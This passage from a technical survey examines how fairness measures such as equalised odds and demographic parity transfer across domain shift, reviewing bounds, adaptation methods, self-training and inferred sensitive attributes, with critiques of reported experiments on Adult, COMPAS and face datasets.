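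The square root term allows for sampling error and depends on the VC dimension v, the largest number of points that classifiers in H can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on two features, v is 3. With 100 cases per sample and 95% confidence, this term alone is then 4.8, although the gap can never exceed 1. The term falls below 1 only at about 3,700 cases per sample. Neural networks have a very large VC dimension, so Schumann and colleagues also give a version based on Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the class can fit random labels. The VC version gives no guarantee for the small samples that motivate the theorem, but it is useful for showing which distances matter.

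The joint errors J₀ and J₁ are each the lowest total error that a single classifier can achieve on one group's negatives across the two domains. For false positive rates these terms are zero, because a classifier that always predicts "negative" makes no errors on negatives. The theorem for equalised odds still includes them, and Schumann and colleagues conclude that some classifier must do well on every group and label in both domains. The simpler derivation shows that the bound holds without this condition. Joint error matters for accuracy because the rule linking inputs to labels may differ between domains. Among people who share a label, no such rule is involved, and the triangle inequality applies directly to their rate of positive predictions.

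### Why alignment has to be separate for each group and label

Ordinary domain adaptation makes the source and target look alike overall, but a minority group can still differ greatly between them. Suppose group 1 makes up 10% of the negatives in both domains. Group 0 looks the same in both, while group 1 differs so much that a classifier can always tell its source cases from its target cases. With the groups combined, the rate of positive predictions among negatives can change by at most 0.10, so the domains appear close. Yet the false positive rate for group 1 could rise from 0 to 1. The fairness bound gives equal weight to each group's distance between domains, regardless of the group's size.

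Aligning each group across domains without regard to the label can also do harm. Suppose half of a group are positive in the source but only 20% in the target, and the classifier is perfect in the source. If the encoder gives the group the same overall distribution of Z in both domains, the classifier selects half of the group in the target too. At least 30% of the group are then false positives, and since 80% are negative, the false positive rate is at least 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

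Equal false positive rates require aligning only the negatives in each group across domains. Equalised odds requires aligning all four combinations of label and group, because a classifier's true positive rates can change freely while its false positive rates stay fixed. If only base rates change, the distance between domains is zero for all four combinations and the equalised odds gap carries over exactly, as Asiaee and Aryan proved.

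The positive cells are often the hardest to fill. A sample of 50 people from a group with a base rate of 10% contains about five positive cases, too few to estimate a distance between distributions.

### From the bound to a loss

Schumann and colleagues turn the bound into a training loss with three kinds of penalty or loss:

total loss = task loss + λ_fair × fairness penalty + λ_align × alignment penalty

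| Part of the loss | Term in the bound | Cases used |
|---|---|---|
| Task loss | None | All labelled cases from both domains |
| Fairness penalty: dependence of Z on A | Source gap | Negatives in the source |
| Alignment penalty for group 0: dependence of Z on the domain | Distance for group 0 | Group 0 negatives from both domains |
| Alignment penalty for group 1: dependence of Z on the domain | Distance for group 1 | Group 1 negatives from both domains |

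No penalty can reduce the sampling-error term, which shrinks only with more labelled cases.

In the adversarial version, three adversaries receive Z. One predicts the sensitive attribute among source negatives. The other two, one for each group, predict whether a case comes from the source or the target. Reversed gradients train the encoder to make all three fail. Separating source from target is also the task of the classifier that estimates the divergence, so an adversary's failure at it suggests but does not prove that the divergence is small.

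The second version replaces the adversaries with maximum mean discrepancy, the kernel comparison of two distributions. Schumann and colleagues found it more stable and used it in their experiments on real data. Unlike the adversarial version, it compares the model's predictions instead of Z, so it would not protect a new classifier trained on the same representation. It also differs in using one alignment penalty for all negatives together, calculated on data with equal numbers from each group.

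Using equal numbers from each group prevents the majority from dominating, but changes in the groups' error rates can still cancel if they go in opposite directions. Suppose both groups have a false positive rate of 0.10 in the source, but their rates in the target are 0.05 and 0.15. The pooled rate is 0.10 in both domains, so an alignment penalty on the pooled predictions could be zero despite the gap of 0.10 between the groups in the target. In the experiments, a separate fairness penalty on the target sample guards against this.

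### A minority whose labels are reversed

Schumann and colleagues first illustrated the bound with artificial data in which each person is a point in the plane. The source has 900 cases from the majority on the left and 100 from the minority on the right, and positives lie above negatives in both groups. In the target, the majority stays the same, while the minority's negatives move up and its positives move down. The researchers trained linear classifiers on the source and tested them on the target.

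When the minority's two clusters did not move, fairness carried over well. When they swapped places completely, the false positive rate was close to 0% for the majority and close to 100% for the minority. The theoretical bound was close to the measured gap when the minority's negatives had moved little. That comparison left out the sampling-error term, which Schumann and colleagues describe as relatively small for large samples and simple classifiers. With at most 100 minority cases in the source, that term would have been at least 4.8 at 95% confidence.

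In the reversed case, if positives and negatives are equally common in the minority, the minority's points have the same overall distribution before and after the reversal. No amount of unlabelled target data would then reveal the change, but a few labelled cases would.

Alignment could not fix this model, though. To align the minority's negatives, the encoder has to give the lower cluster in the source and the upper cluster in the target the same representation. Since the lower cluster in the target contains the positives, the classifier could reach equal false positive rates only by losing its ability to distinguish positives from negatives in the minority. A classifier trained on the target sample alone would do much better here.

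### Results on Adult and COMPAS

The experiments on real data used the Adult census records and COMPAS, the dataset of criminal defendants. Schumann and colleagues treated one sensitive attribute as the source and another as the target. For example, the developer has 1,000 people from each of two racial groups, white and non-white, and wants equal false positive rates for men and women, with only 50 to 1,000 people of each gender available for that purpose. They compared four ways of training and averaged each over 30 runs:

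- a fairness penalty on the source attribute only
- a fairness penalty on the target attribute only
- both fairness penalties
- both fairness penalties and the alignment penalty

The table gives the false positive rate gaps for the target attribute with the smallest and largest target samples.

| Dataset and transfer | Target cases per group | Source only | Target only | Both | Both with alignment |
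|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, race to gender | 50 | 0.061 | 0.035 | 0.020 | 0.008 |
| Adult, race to gender | 1,000 | 0.061 | 0.021 | 0.015 | 0.020 |
| Adult, gender to race | 50 | 0.038 | 0.033 | 0.032 | 0.020 |
| Adult, gender to race | 1,000 | 0.038 | 0.027 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 50 | 0.040 | 0.070 | 0.035 | 0.019 |
| COMPAS, race to gender | 1,000 | 0.040 | 0.034 | 0.028 | 0.018 |
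| COMPAS, gender to race | 50 | 0.027 | 0.041 | 0.009 | 0.001 |
| COMPAS, gender to race | 1,000 | 0.027 | 0.021 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Alignment gave the smallest gap in 13 of 16 comparisons, counting the intermediate sample sizes. Its advantage had disappeared on Adult at 1,000 cases per group, where a fairness penalty on the target sample works well by itself, but it remained on COMPAS. The COMPAS results also show that relying on a tiny sample is risky, because with 50 cases per group, a fairness penalty on the target attribute alone gave larger gaps than one on the source attribute alone.

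On Adult, a fairness penalty for gender also reduced the gap between racial groups, without any special effort to do so. Schumann and colleagues call this natural transfer. Because of it, the source-only results already include some benefit for the target attribute.

These results are weaker evidence than they appear. Each figure is the smallest gap a method achieved on the target, but a developer has to choose the penalty weights before knowing the true target gap. Fifty cases per group are too few to guide that choice, because the standard error of 0.06 in the opening example is larger than almost every difference in the table.

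A small gap can also come from a poor model. An and colleagues point out that a model with constant output has no equalised odds gap. On Adult, such a model could predict a low income for everyone and still be right about most people. Schumann and colleagues plot accuracy against the penalty weights in an appendix, but their table of smallest gaps doesn't report accuracy.

For race to gender on Adult, the gap with alignment grew from 0.008 to 0.020 as the target sample grew from 50 to 1,000 cases per group. This is hard to explain, because more target data should narrow the gap, or at least not widen it. At 50 cases, the gap with alignment was 0.012 smaller than with either fairness penalty. That difference is about two and a half standard errors across the 30 runs, but this doesn't account for choosing the best weights afterwards.

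A more basic problem is that the source and target are two attributes of the same dataset. The people, their features and the rule linking features to income stay the same. The only changes are the grouping and the mix of people, which shifts because equal numbers are drawn from each group. The experiments therefore test whether fairness for one attribute helps with another, which is useful to know when few records include the second attribute. They don't test a move to a new hospital or state, where the inputs may also differ.

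The choice of error rate also matters. On Adult, a false positive is a low-income person the model predicts has a high income. If a lender used the model, this mistake would benefit the applicant, and the gap leaves out the more harmful mistake of rejecting someone with a high income. On COMPAS, a false positive is the harmful error, but the label comes from the risk tool's own score instead of later arrests. A gap near zero there means the model departs from the tool's scores equally often in each group, and any unfairness in those scores remains.

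### Limits on a shift that has not happened yet

A developer with no target sample may be willing to assume a limit on how much each group will change. In *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift*, Chen, Raab and colleagues (2022) calculate the largest gap that this limit allows. Their two main results concern demographic parity.

The first covers changes in the inputs. For one group, let ω(x) be how many times as common input x is in the target as in the source. The average of ω over the source is 1, and the group's target rate of positive predictions is the source average of ω × Ŷ. The change in the rate is therefore the covariance of ω and Ŷ, which cannot exceed the product of their standard deviations. If β is the group's source rate of positive predictions, Ŷ has variance β(1 − β), and so

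target gap ≤ source gap + √(β₀(1 − β₀) Var(ω₀)) + √(β₁(1 − β₁) Var(ω₁))

If each ω has a variance of 0.04, inputs are typically about 20% more or less common in the target than in the source. The target gap can then exceed the source gap by up to 0.20 if the model selects half of each group, or by up to 0.12 if it selects 10% of each. Chen and colleagues state the theorem for covariate shift, where the relation between inputs and labels stays the same, but the derivation doesn't use that assumption because demographic parity doesn't involve labels.

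The second result covers base rates. If group a's base rate changes by at most Bₐ and the inputs for each label and group stay the same, then for two groups

target gap ≤ source gap + B₀ × |TPR₀ − FPR₀| + B₁ × |TPR₁ − FPR₁|

In the earlier example of a model with a true positive rate (TPR) of 0.8 and a false positive rate (FPR) of 0.2, a fall of 0.30 in one group's base rate raised the parity gap by 0.18, the most the bound allows. If both groups' base rates fall by 0.30, the bound allows an increase of 0.36, but the actual gap stays at zero. Like the triangle inequality, the bound ignores the direction of each change. It also grows with TPR − FPR, so a more accurate classifier has a weaker guarantee of demographic parity.

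These bounds use more information about the classifier than the H-divergence does, and they assume more about the shift. Schumann and colleagues' distances cover every classifier in a class and any kind of shift, but they need labelled cases from the target. Chen and colleagues need only a limit on the shift, but someone has to justify that limit. When inputs have many features, even a target sample gives a poor estimate of the variance of ω.

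Chen and colleagues tested the bounds on census data from about 1.6 million people, using income above $50,000 as the label and sex as the sensitive attribute. A statistical test suggested that features such as race and working hours differed between states far more than income did, while income changed more than any feature between 2014 and 2018. They therefore applied the input bound to moves between states and the base-rate bound to changes over time. The base-rate bound was larger than the real change in the parity gap but of the same order of magnitude. The input bound was useful for only some of the classification thresholds they tried. *A Theoretical Survey on Foundation Models* (2024) describes other bounds, which use the Wasserstein distance for demographic parity and the Jensen-Shannon distance for equalised odds.

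If only the group proportions will change, a developer doesn't need a target sample or a limit on the change. Taturyan and colleagues train a weighted mixture of classifiers, each fitted to reweighted data, so that the overall rate of positive predictions stays near a chosen level across a range of proportions.

A cruder check needs only the average features of the target population. Slack, Friedler and Givental (2019), in *Fairness Warnings and Fair-MAML*, trained a network on COMPAS to satisfy demographic parity, then made 2,000 altered copies of the data by changing the features' averages. The network was unfair on 800 of them, by the rule that one group's rate of favourable predictions should be at least 80% of the other's. A simple score predicted which:

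score = 20 × (change in average prior offences) − 2 × (change in average age)

A score below −1 is a warning. If defendants elsewhere are three years older on average and have the same number of prior offences, the score is −6. The score was right for 88% of the altered copies held out for testing, but a similar score for crime rates in American communities was right for only 71%. Real populations differ in more than their averages, so the absence of a warning is not evidence of fairness.

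### Learning from ten labelled cases

Slack and colleagues also asked how few labelled cases are enough for training. Their method, Fair-MAML, is a form of meta-learning, which prepares a model on many related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. For each training task, the program draws K labelled cases and takes one step from the shared starting weights w:

w′ = w − α × gradient of (task loss + γ × fairness penalty)

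It then measures the same total on K new cases using w′, and adjusts w so that this total would have been lower. After thousands of repetitions, w is a starting point from which a single step on K cases should produce an accurate and fair model. For demographic parity, the penalty is 1 minus the average predicted probability of a favourable outcome in the protected group. Reducing this penalty raises that group's rate without taking the other group's rate into account, so the protected group's rate could end up higher than the other group's.

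Unlike Schumann and colleagues, Slack and colleagues tested their method, Fair-MAML, on separate populations. They predicted whether American communities had high rates of violent crime, treating each state as a task. They trained the model on 25 states and adapted it to each of five others using 10 labelled communities. Fair-MAML balanced accuracy and fairness better than an ordinary network trained with the same penalty and then fine-tuned.

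LAFTR, the adversarial method of Madras and colleagues, gave no useful results with 10 communities, reasonable results with 30, and results similar to Fair-MAML's with 50. A likely reason is that its classifier has to learn the new task from scratch, even though the encoder is already trained. Slack and colleagues acknowledge that LAFTR was not designed for so little data. Their evidence on fairness is also limited, because a state could have as few as 10 communities left for testing, so one different prediction can greatly change a group's rate.

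Later methods try to compensate for the shortage of cases. *Fair Few-shot Learning with Auxiliary Sets* (2023) adds those cases from the training tasks that would push the model's fairness in a similar direction to the new task's own cases. *Fairness-Aware Few-Shot Learning for Audio-Visual Stress Detection* (2025) applies an equalised odds penalty during adaptation, because a small sample with an uneven mix of men and women can bias the model. It also adds a loss that keeps the scores for positive and negative predictions well apart, so that decisions depend less on individual cases.

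### What the sample should contain

A small sample may work better if its composition differs from the target's. In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) fine-tuned all the weights of pretrained image models on small sets of celebrity photographs. In one experiment, the label was whether a person had bags under the eyes, and women made up 20% of the people with that label. They changed this share in the 1,024 fine-tuning images but not in the test images.

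| Women's share of positive fine-tuning images | Ranking accuracy (AUC) | Difference in false positive rates, women minus men |
|---|---|---|
| 20%, as in the test images | 0.88 | −0.46 |
| 30% | 0.88 | −0.27 |
| 40% | 0.85 | −0.05 |

With a share of 40%, the difference almost disappeared and the AUC fell slightly. Giving more weight to existing images, without collecting new ones, achieved part of the improvement, with a difference of −0.17 and an AUC of 0.86 at an effective share of 40%. With only 128 images, the share had to change more to have an effect.

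In Wang and Russakovsky's experiments, the number of images needed to overwrite a pretrained model's bias depended on the label being predicted. They compared a model pretrained to recognise gender with a less biased one. When the new task was to predict whether someone was wearing earrings, the two models were equally fair after fine-tuning on about 512 images. They needed about 4,096 when the task was to predict bags under the eyes, which are harder to recognise than gender.

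Steed and colleagues found earlier that balancing the fine-tuning data barely changed the disparities in their occupation classifier. Their result is not directly comparable with Wang and Russakovsky's, who set up a strong link between gender and a single label and then weakened it, whereas biographies contain many gendered words that remain informative after the data are balanced. Salman and colleagues had also found that bias persisted in image models after fine-tuning on unbiased data. Wang and Russakovsky attribute this to keeping some of the pretrained layers frozen.

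## What can be done when the target data have no labels?

Developers often cannot get even a small labelled sample, because outcomes such as loan defaults take years to appear. Schumann and colleagues align the domains separately for each label and group, which a developer cannot do without labels for the target cases.

No method can solve this problem in general. As *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) explains, unlabelled data may not show which shift has occurred, so a developer must assume some similarity between source and target. For example, in the artificial data with a reversed minority, the inputs can look the same before and after the labels swap.

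Asiaee and Aryan assume that only base rates change within each group, which lets them estimate even the target error rate without labels. On resampled Adult data, their method for restoring demographic parity worked whether the groups' base rates moved apart or together. It reduced the parity gap from 0.216 to 0.006 with base rates of 0.08 and 0.45, and from 0.149 to 0.004 with base rates of 0.20 and 0.25. If the unchanged classifier's error rates had been equal in both groups, its gap in the second case could not have exceeded 0.05, so most of the 0.149 came from unequal error rates, which were already present in the source.

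### Demographic parity on unlabelled data

Demographic parity does not involve labels, so a developer who knows the target's group memberships can apply a dependence penalty to the target data directly. Stan and Rostami (2023), in *Preserving Fairness in AI under Domain Shift*, combined this with domain alignment:

total loss = task loss on source + α × attribute penalty on source + β × attribute penalty on target + γ × distance between domains

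An adversary supplies both attribute penalties. The distance between the source and target representations is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects both sets onto many random directions, measures how far the source values must move along each direction to match the target values, and averages the results.

Stan and Rostami tested the method on deliberately different parts of standard datasets, with sex as the sensitive attribute. In one split of the Adult dataset, the source was white people with more than 12 years of education and the target was non-white people with less than 12. Each cell below gives the result for plain training, then for the full method. Equal opportunity here compares true positive rates, and a balanced accuracy of 0.50 is no better than guessing.

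| Dataset and features that define the split | Balanced accuracy | Demographic parity gap | Equal opportunity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult: race, education | 0.63 → 0.62 | 0.34 → 0.01 | 0.53 → 0.05 |
| Adult: race, age | 0.60 → 0.62 | 0.24 → 0.00 | 0.25 → 0.19 |
| Adult: age, education | 0.59 → 0.52 | 0.90 → 0.01 | 0.92 → 0.06 |
| COMPAS: age, prior offences | 0.54 → 0.53 | 0.29 → 0.00 | 0.27 → 0.05 |
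| COMPAS: race, age, prior offences | 0.49 → 0.65 | 0.33 → 0.15 | 0.56 → 0.17 |
| COMPAS: race, age, prior offences, charge | 0.57 → 0.50 | 1.00 → 1.00 | 1.00 → 1.00 |

The parity gap almost disappeared in four of the six splits, but the model was little better than guessing in two of these. On the last COMPAS split, the model gave positive predictions to everyone of one sex and nobody of the other. Stan and Rostami attribute this failure to the small size of the split.

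Aligning the domains as a whole may also have lowered accuracy, because base rates differed. In the split by race and education, 47% of people in the source had high incomes but only 9% in the target. With perfect alignment, a classifier that made no errors in the source would predict high incomes for 47% of people in the target too, so its false positive rate there would be at least about 0.42. Stan and Rostami did not test the alignment and the target penalty separately, so the improvement in parity may come mainly from the penalty, which directly penalizes the gap in the target.

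### Learning from the model's own predictions

Equalised odds requires labels, and the model's own predictions on the target data, called pseudo-labels, cannot replace them for measuring the gap between groups. Every model has a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0 in both groups when judged by its own predictions, so the measured gap is always zero.

Pseudo-labels are also a poor basis for aligning each label and group. Suppose half of each group is positive, and the model has a false positive rate of 0.10 in both groups but a true positive rate of 0.90 in group 0 and 0.60 in group 1. Among the people it labels negative, 10% of group 0 and 31% of group 1 are actually positive. An alignment penalty on these predicted negatives would affect the two groups differently without anyone intending it.

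An and colleagues instead use pseudo-labels to make the model's predictions consistent. They alter each image in ways that should not change the right answer, such as rotating it, and train the model to give the same prediction as before. If the alterations resemble the differences between the domains, a model whose predictions stay the same should also work in the new domain.

Each round of training has three parts:

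1. The model learns from labelled source images, with the adversarial penalty from LAFTR to equalise its error rates across groups.
2. The model from the previous round, called the teacher, predicts a label for every source and target image. The program keeps only the predictions in which the teacher has high confidence.
3. The current model, called the student, sees a strongly altered version of each of these images and learns to predict the teacher's label.

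The third part is the consistency loss. Ordinary self-training averages it over all images, so a group with few confident predictions has little influence. An and colleagues calculate it separately for each combination of pseudo-label y and true group a:

consistency loss = Σ λ(y, a) × L(y, a)

L(y, a) is the group's average loss, with the loss for images below the confidence threshold counted as zero. The weight λ(y, a) is inversely proportional to the group's number of confident predictions, and the four weights add up to 1. If the teacher is confident about 400, 400, 100 and 100 images in the four groups, the weights are 0.1, 0.1, 0.4 and 0.4. When the groups are equal in size, these weights give the confident images in each group the same total influence.

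### Why consistency might spread correct labels

The theory behind the method assumes intra-group expansion, which means that any small set of images has many neighbours in its own group. Two images are neighbours if they share a label and group and some alteration makes them nearly identical. With an expansion factor c of 5, for example, a set that makes up 10% of a group must have neighbours that make up at least 50% of the group.

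Suppose the teacher mislabels that 10%. A student that copied these mistakes but labelled the neighbours correctly would give different labels to nearly identical images, which the consistency loss penalises. If the teacher labels most of the group correctly, the student can reduce the loss by correcting the mistakes. Correct labels can spread this way from source images to target images, provided chains of neighbours connect the two domains.

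The theorem bounds the equalised odds gap, which An and colleagues define as the average of the two error-rate differences:

gap ≤ 2/(c − 1) × (γ + μ + c × R)

Here γ is the largest difference between the teacher's error rates in any two of the four combinations of label and group. The student may disagree with the teacher on at most a share μ of the images in each combination. R is the share of images for which an alteration changes the student's answer, measured in the combination where that share is largest. With c = 5, γ = μ = 0.05 and R = 0.01, the gap is at most 0.075. If R rises to 0.05 in just one combination, the bound rises to 0.175. This is why it helps to balance consistency across groups instead of maximising the average.

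The conditions are demanding. The teacher's error rate must be below one third in every combination, and c cannot exceed 1 divided by the upper limit on that rate. The teacher must also be reasonably fair in both domains, which is what the developer is trying to achieve. An and colleagues acknowledge that no such teacher is available in practice, and hope that the teacher they have improves from round to round. The bound applies to an equal mixture of source and target, so if the source gap is zero, the gap in the target alone can be up to twice the bound.

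### From one collection of faces to another

An and colleagues tested the method on two collections of face photographs, with gender as the label and race (white or Black) as the sensitive attribute. The source was UTKFace, with about 8,600 training images, and the target was FairFace, with about 24,600. The table gives averages over five runs, with gaps in percentage points.

| Training | Source accuracy | Source gap | Target accuracy | Target gap |
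|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 92.9% | 4.8 | 74.5% | 9.9 |
| LAFTR | 93.2% | 2.4 | 74.4% | 9.8 |
| LAFTR with domain alignment | 91.3% | 2.7 | 74.3% | 8.3 |
| LAFTR with ordinary self-training | 96.6% | 2.2 | 83.9% | 9.3 |
| LAFTR with balanced self-training | 96.1% | 2.6 | 85.5% | 5.7 |

The adversarial penalty halved the gap in the source domain but had almost no effect in the target domain. Ordinary self-training raised target accuracy by over nine points, but most of the unfairness remained. In the target domain, groups with more consistent predictions also had higher accuracy, and ordinary self-training had made predictions much more consistent for some groups than for others.

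The advantage of balanced self-training over domain alignment depends on the fairness method. When CFair, which uses a separate adversary for each label, replaced LAFTR, the gap was 5.3 with domain alignment and 5.4 with balanced self-training. The two differed mainly in accuracy, which was 74.6% with alignment and 84.5% with self-training.

The comparison also relies on labels that a developer in this setting would not have. For every method that used target images, An and colleagues chose the final model by its accuracy minus its gap on labelled target validation images. They chose the plain and LAFTR models using source data. Some of the improvement over those two models may come from this difference in selection.

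In a second experiment, with 5,000 source images, about 53,000 target images and groups of white and non-white people, balanced self-training lost its fairness advantage. Its target gap was 7.0, compared with 6.1 for plain training and 6.6 for ordinary self-training, although its accuracy was 84.7%, against 73.5% for plain training. An and colleagues describe the results as consistent with the first experiment. That is true of their other measure, the variance of accuracy across the four combinations of gender and race, which was less than half as large with balanced self-training as with plain training. But the two labels here are male and female, so this variance also includes differences in accuracy between labels and can fall without any improvement between races.

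### Which parts of the method matter

An and colleagues repeated the first experiment with parts of the method removed.

| Version | Target accuracy | Target gap |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 85.5% | 5.7 |
| No consistency loss on target images | 82.4% | 5.9 |
| No consistency loss on source images | 82.5% | 8.2 |
| Equal weights for the four combinations | 84.3% | 7.7 |
| Teacher fixed at the fair source model | 79.1% | 6.7 |

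In the second row, training omits the consistency loss on target images, so it uses target data only to choose the final model. Surprisingly, the gap was still almost as small as with the full method, and accuracy was eight points higher than with LAFTR alone. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from altering source images, although using target images in training did reduce the variance across the four combinations by more than half.

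The choice of alterations affects accuracy and fairness differently. With only cropping and flipping, target accuracy was 77.3%, but the gap was 4.3, smaller than with the full set. An and colleagues also tried 14 alterations one at a time. The largest target gaps came from changing colour, changing contrast and "solarising", which inverts bright pixels. They left these three out of the main experiment because such alterations may change a person's apparent race, so that the image no longer belongs to the same group. They kept brightness changes, although these could have the same effect.

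The method works best when the developer knows exactly what will change. In the domain-shift experiment with coloured objects, the source contained only the two smallest of eight object sizes. Cropping or padding an image changes the object's apparent size, so these alterations reproduce the shift almost perfectly. Balanced self-training kept both accuracy and fairness high in the target. Ordinary self-training kept accuracy high but could increase bias, and domain alignment did not help with accuracy or fairness.

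Suitable alterations are much harder to find for tables of personal data. An and colleagues trained an income model on 2018 census data from California, with the other states as the target and sex as the sensitive attribute. In each step they changed half of the ten features at random, but left occupation, type of employer and sex unchanged. They assumed, for example, that two people who differ only by five years in age, or only in place of birth, have similar incomes. The method reduced the gap in most states compared with LAFTR and ordinary self-training, and accuracy improved slightly.

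However, these alterations do not imitate how states differ. The theory assumes that the right answer for a given input is the same in both domains, but the same job can pay more than $50,000 in California and less in a state with lower wages. The model could not learn this difference from Californian records, however they were altered.

### Unequal pseudo-labels

Even with good alterations, a group can fare worse if its pseudo-labels are less accurate. The confidence threshold can also affect groups unequally. *Beyond Aggregate Calibration* (2026), a study of credit default prediction, found that filtering cases by confidence removed true defaults at different rates in different income groups. If most of a group's positive cases fall below the threshold, the student learns about that group mainly from its negative cases.

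Self-training can also widen existing differences. When An and colleagues tested ordinary self-training on CIFAR-10, a dataset of everyday objects, with 500 labelled images, it helped the classes that were already easy to recognise much more than the difficult ones. Their weights improved results for the difficult classes. However, the weights depend on how many confident predictions a group has, not on how many are correct, so a group gets no extra weight when the teacher is confidently wrong about it.

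If the source data contain no examples of a group, the teacher has no correct labels to spread to it. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation for Binary Classification with an Unobservable Source Subpopulation* (2025) develops a method for this case that explicitly models which part of the population is missing.

### When the sensitive attribute is missing

All the methods so far require data on which group each person in the target belongs to. Leteno and colleagues note that privacy rules such as the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation can make this information difficult to collect or use. A developer may then have outcomes for the target but no sensitive attributes, which is the reverse of the problem An and colleagues address.

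FairDA, a method from 2022, uses two networks to handle missing sensitive attributes in the target. The first learns to predict A from source data, while a domain adversary makes its features similar in source and target. This network then assigns a predicted attribute Â to everyone in the target. The second network is trained on the target's labels to predict Y, while another adversary tries to recover Â from that network's representation.

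In one test on COMPAS, the source was 881 defendants under 24 whose sex was known, and the target was 4,397 older defendants. Plain training on the target gave a demographic parity gap of 0.128. FairDA reduced it to 0.050, with accuracy falling from 0.677 to 0.661. Without the domain adversary the gap was 0.062, so most of the improvement came from inferring the attribute, and a little came from adaptation. With race as the attribute, the gap fell from 0.141 to 0.085, but accuracy fell from 0.675 to 0.611. In four other tests, on census records, online comments and celebrity faces, the gap fell by about a fifth.

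### What errors in the inferred attribute do

FairDA's theorem says that removing dependence on Â also removes dependence on A, under two assumptions. Among people in the same true group, errors in Â must be unrelated to the representation, and Â must contain some information about A. Each predicted group is then a mixture of the two true groups, so

gap between predicted groups = k × gap between true groups

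where k = P(A = 1 | Â = 1) − P(A = 1 | Â = 0)

If the prediction is right for 80% of people in each of two equal groups, k is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, and a true gap of 0.20 appears as 0.12. Reducing the visible gap to zero also reduces the true gap to zero, but in practice training stops short of zero, and the remaining true gap is larger than the visible one. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) describes an earlier result with the same pattern, in which the error in an estimated gap is proportional to both the error in the inferred attribute and the true gap.

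Errors in the attribute labels also weaken the penalty. Measures such as MMD² depend on the square of the difference between groups, so if errors multiply that difference by k, they multiply the penalty by k². If 30% of the labels in two equal groups are wrong at random, k is 0.4 and the penalty is 16% of what it would be with correct labels. A larger λ can compensate in principle, but it also amplifies the sampling noise in each batch.

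Shkabrii and colleagues measured the effect on CelebA, where their method reduced the demographic parity gap from 52.8 to 18.3 points with correct attributes. When they reversed 10% of the attribute labels at random, the gap was 28.3. Reversing 30% removed the benefit entirely. Missing labels did less harm. Deleting 30% left a gap of 28.0, and deleting half left a gap of 36.7. This suggests developers should leave uncertain attributes blank instead of guessing them. But the deletions in this experiment were random, whereas people whose group is hard to infer may differ from the rest.

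The theorem doesn't apply when errors aren't random, and real errors rarely are. Suppose a city has four districts of equal size, in which 90%, 60%, 40% and 10% of residents belong to group 1. The best guess from address alone assigns everyone in the first two districts to group 1 and everyone else to group 0, which is right for 75% of people. If a lender accepts only the residents of the first and third districts, it accepts half of each predicted group, so the visible gap in acceptance rates is zero. But it accepts 65% of the people who are truly in group 1 and 35% of those in group 0.

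*Geometry of Relaxed Fair Regression* (2026) proves with counterexamples that a prediction can be independent of the best guess of an attribute and still depend on the attribute itself. This is a practical concern when race is inferred from names and addresses. *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (2026) found that mistakes in inferred race varied with the racial make-up and economic conditions of a ZIP code, and were correlated with price differences that the audit's other variables did not explain.

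### Borrowing an attribute predictor from other texts

Leteno and colleagues give a bound that holds even when the errors are not random. They state it for the Wasserstein dependency measure, but for two equal groups and a yes-or-no prediction it becomes

true parity gap ≤ gap between predicted groups + 4 × error rate of the attribute predictor

An error rate of 2% can therefore hide a gap of up to 0.08. In the example with four districts, the error rate is 25% and the bound is 1, so it guarantees nothing. When the attribute predictor comes from another dataset, its error rate in the target is also unknown. It is at most the error rate in the source, plus half the divergence between the domains, plus the lowest total error that one predictor can achieve on both.

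Leteno and colleagues tested this approach on short online biographies, with 28 occupations as the labels and gender as the sensitive attribute. They trained the occupation classifier on the biographies' own labels, but the gender predictor could be trained on other data, either 8,640 artificial sentences written to test sentiment analysis or 2,700 machine-generated descriptions of people. They also made a version of the descriptions without gendered words, to make the transfer harder. For that version they tried domain adaptation, which adds the Wasserstein distance between the two domains' representations to the gender predictor's loss.

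The gap below is the root-mean-square difference between men's and women's true positive rates across occupations, in percentage points.

| Source of the gender predictor | Its accuracy on the biographies | Occupation accuracy | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (no fairness penalty) | – | 82.3% | 14.9 |
| 1% of the biographies | 99.0% | 82.4% | 11.0 |
| Artificial sentences | 98.1% | 82.2% | 11.1 |
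| Generated descriptions | 98.4% | 82.4% | 11.1 |
| Descriptions without gendered words | 75.3% | 82.5% | 13.2 |
| The same, with domain adaptation | 98.0% | 82.4% | 11.3 |

A predictor trained on other data worked as well as one trained on the biographies, as long as it was accurate. Even with the best predictor, the penalty removed only about a quarter of the gap, so most of the unfairness had a cause other than missing attributes.

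The domain adaptation result depends on the weight of the distance term. The table shows the result for a weight of 1. With weights of 0.5 and 2, the predictor was still about 96% accurate, but the gaps were 12.6 and 12.8, so over a third of the improvement was lost. Leteno and colleagues also appear to have used the predictor's accuracy on the biographies to decide when to stop training. Measuring that accuracy requires the recorded genders, which the method is meant to do without.

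Gender is unusually easy to infer here because the biographies still contained pronouns. Dialect was harder to infer in a set of tweets written in Standard American or African American English, where the task was to classify sentiment as positive or negative. The dialect predictor, trained on the same collection, was right for 88.5% of tweets. Under the bound, an error rate of 11.5% could leave a gap of 0.46 undetected, but the measured gap in true positive rates fell from 38.8 to 8.6 points.

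This success depended on applying the dependence penalty to the predictor's internal features. When Leteno and colleagues applied it to the final yes-or-no predictions instead, the gap was 35.0 points. The features can show how strongly a tweet resembles each dialect, whereas a yes-or-no prediction can be the same for a borderline case and a clear one.

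## Can fairness carry over to a domain never seen in training?

A developer with no data from the target domain can only compare the source domains with one another. Pham, Zhang and Zhang (2023), in *Fairness and Accuracy under Domain Generalization*, point out that most of the American patient data used to train medical models comes from California, Massachusetts and New York. A developer could treat these three states as source domains and hope that whatever holds in all of them also holds in Ohio. Pham and colleagues were the first to work out in theory when fairness would carry over to an unseen domain.

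### A bound that training can only partly reduce

Their measure of fairness is a version of equalised odds. It takes the difference between two groups' average predicted probabilities among people with a positive label, and adds the same difference among people with a negative label, so it cannot exceed 2. For any encoder and classifier,

target gap ≤ average source gap + √2 × distance from target to nearest source + √2 × spread among sources

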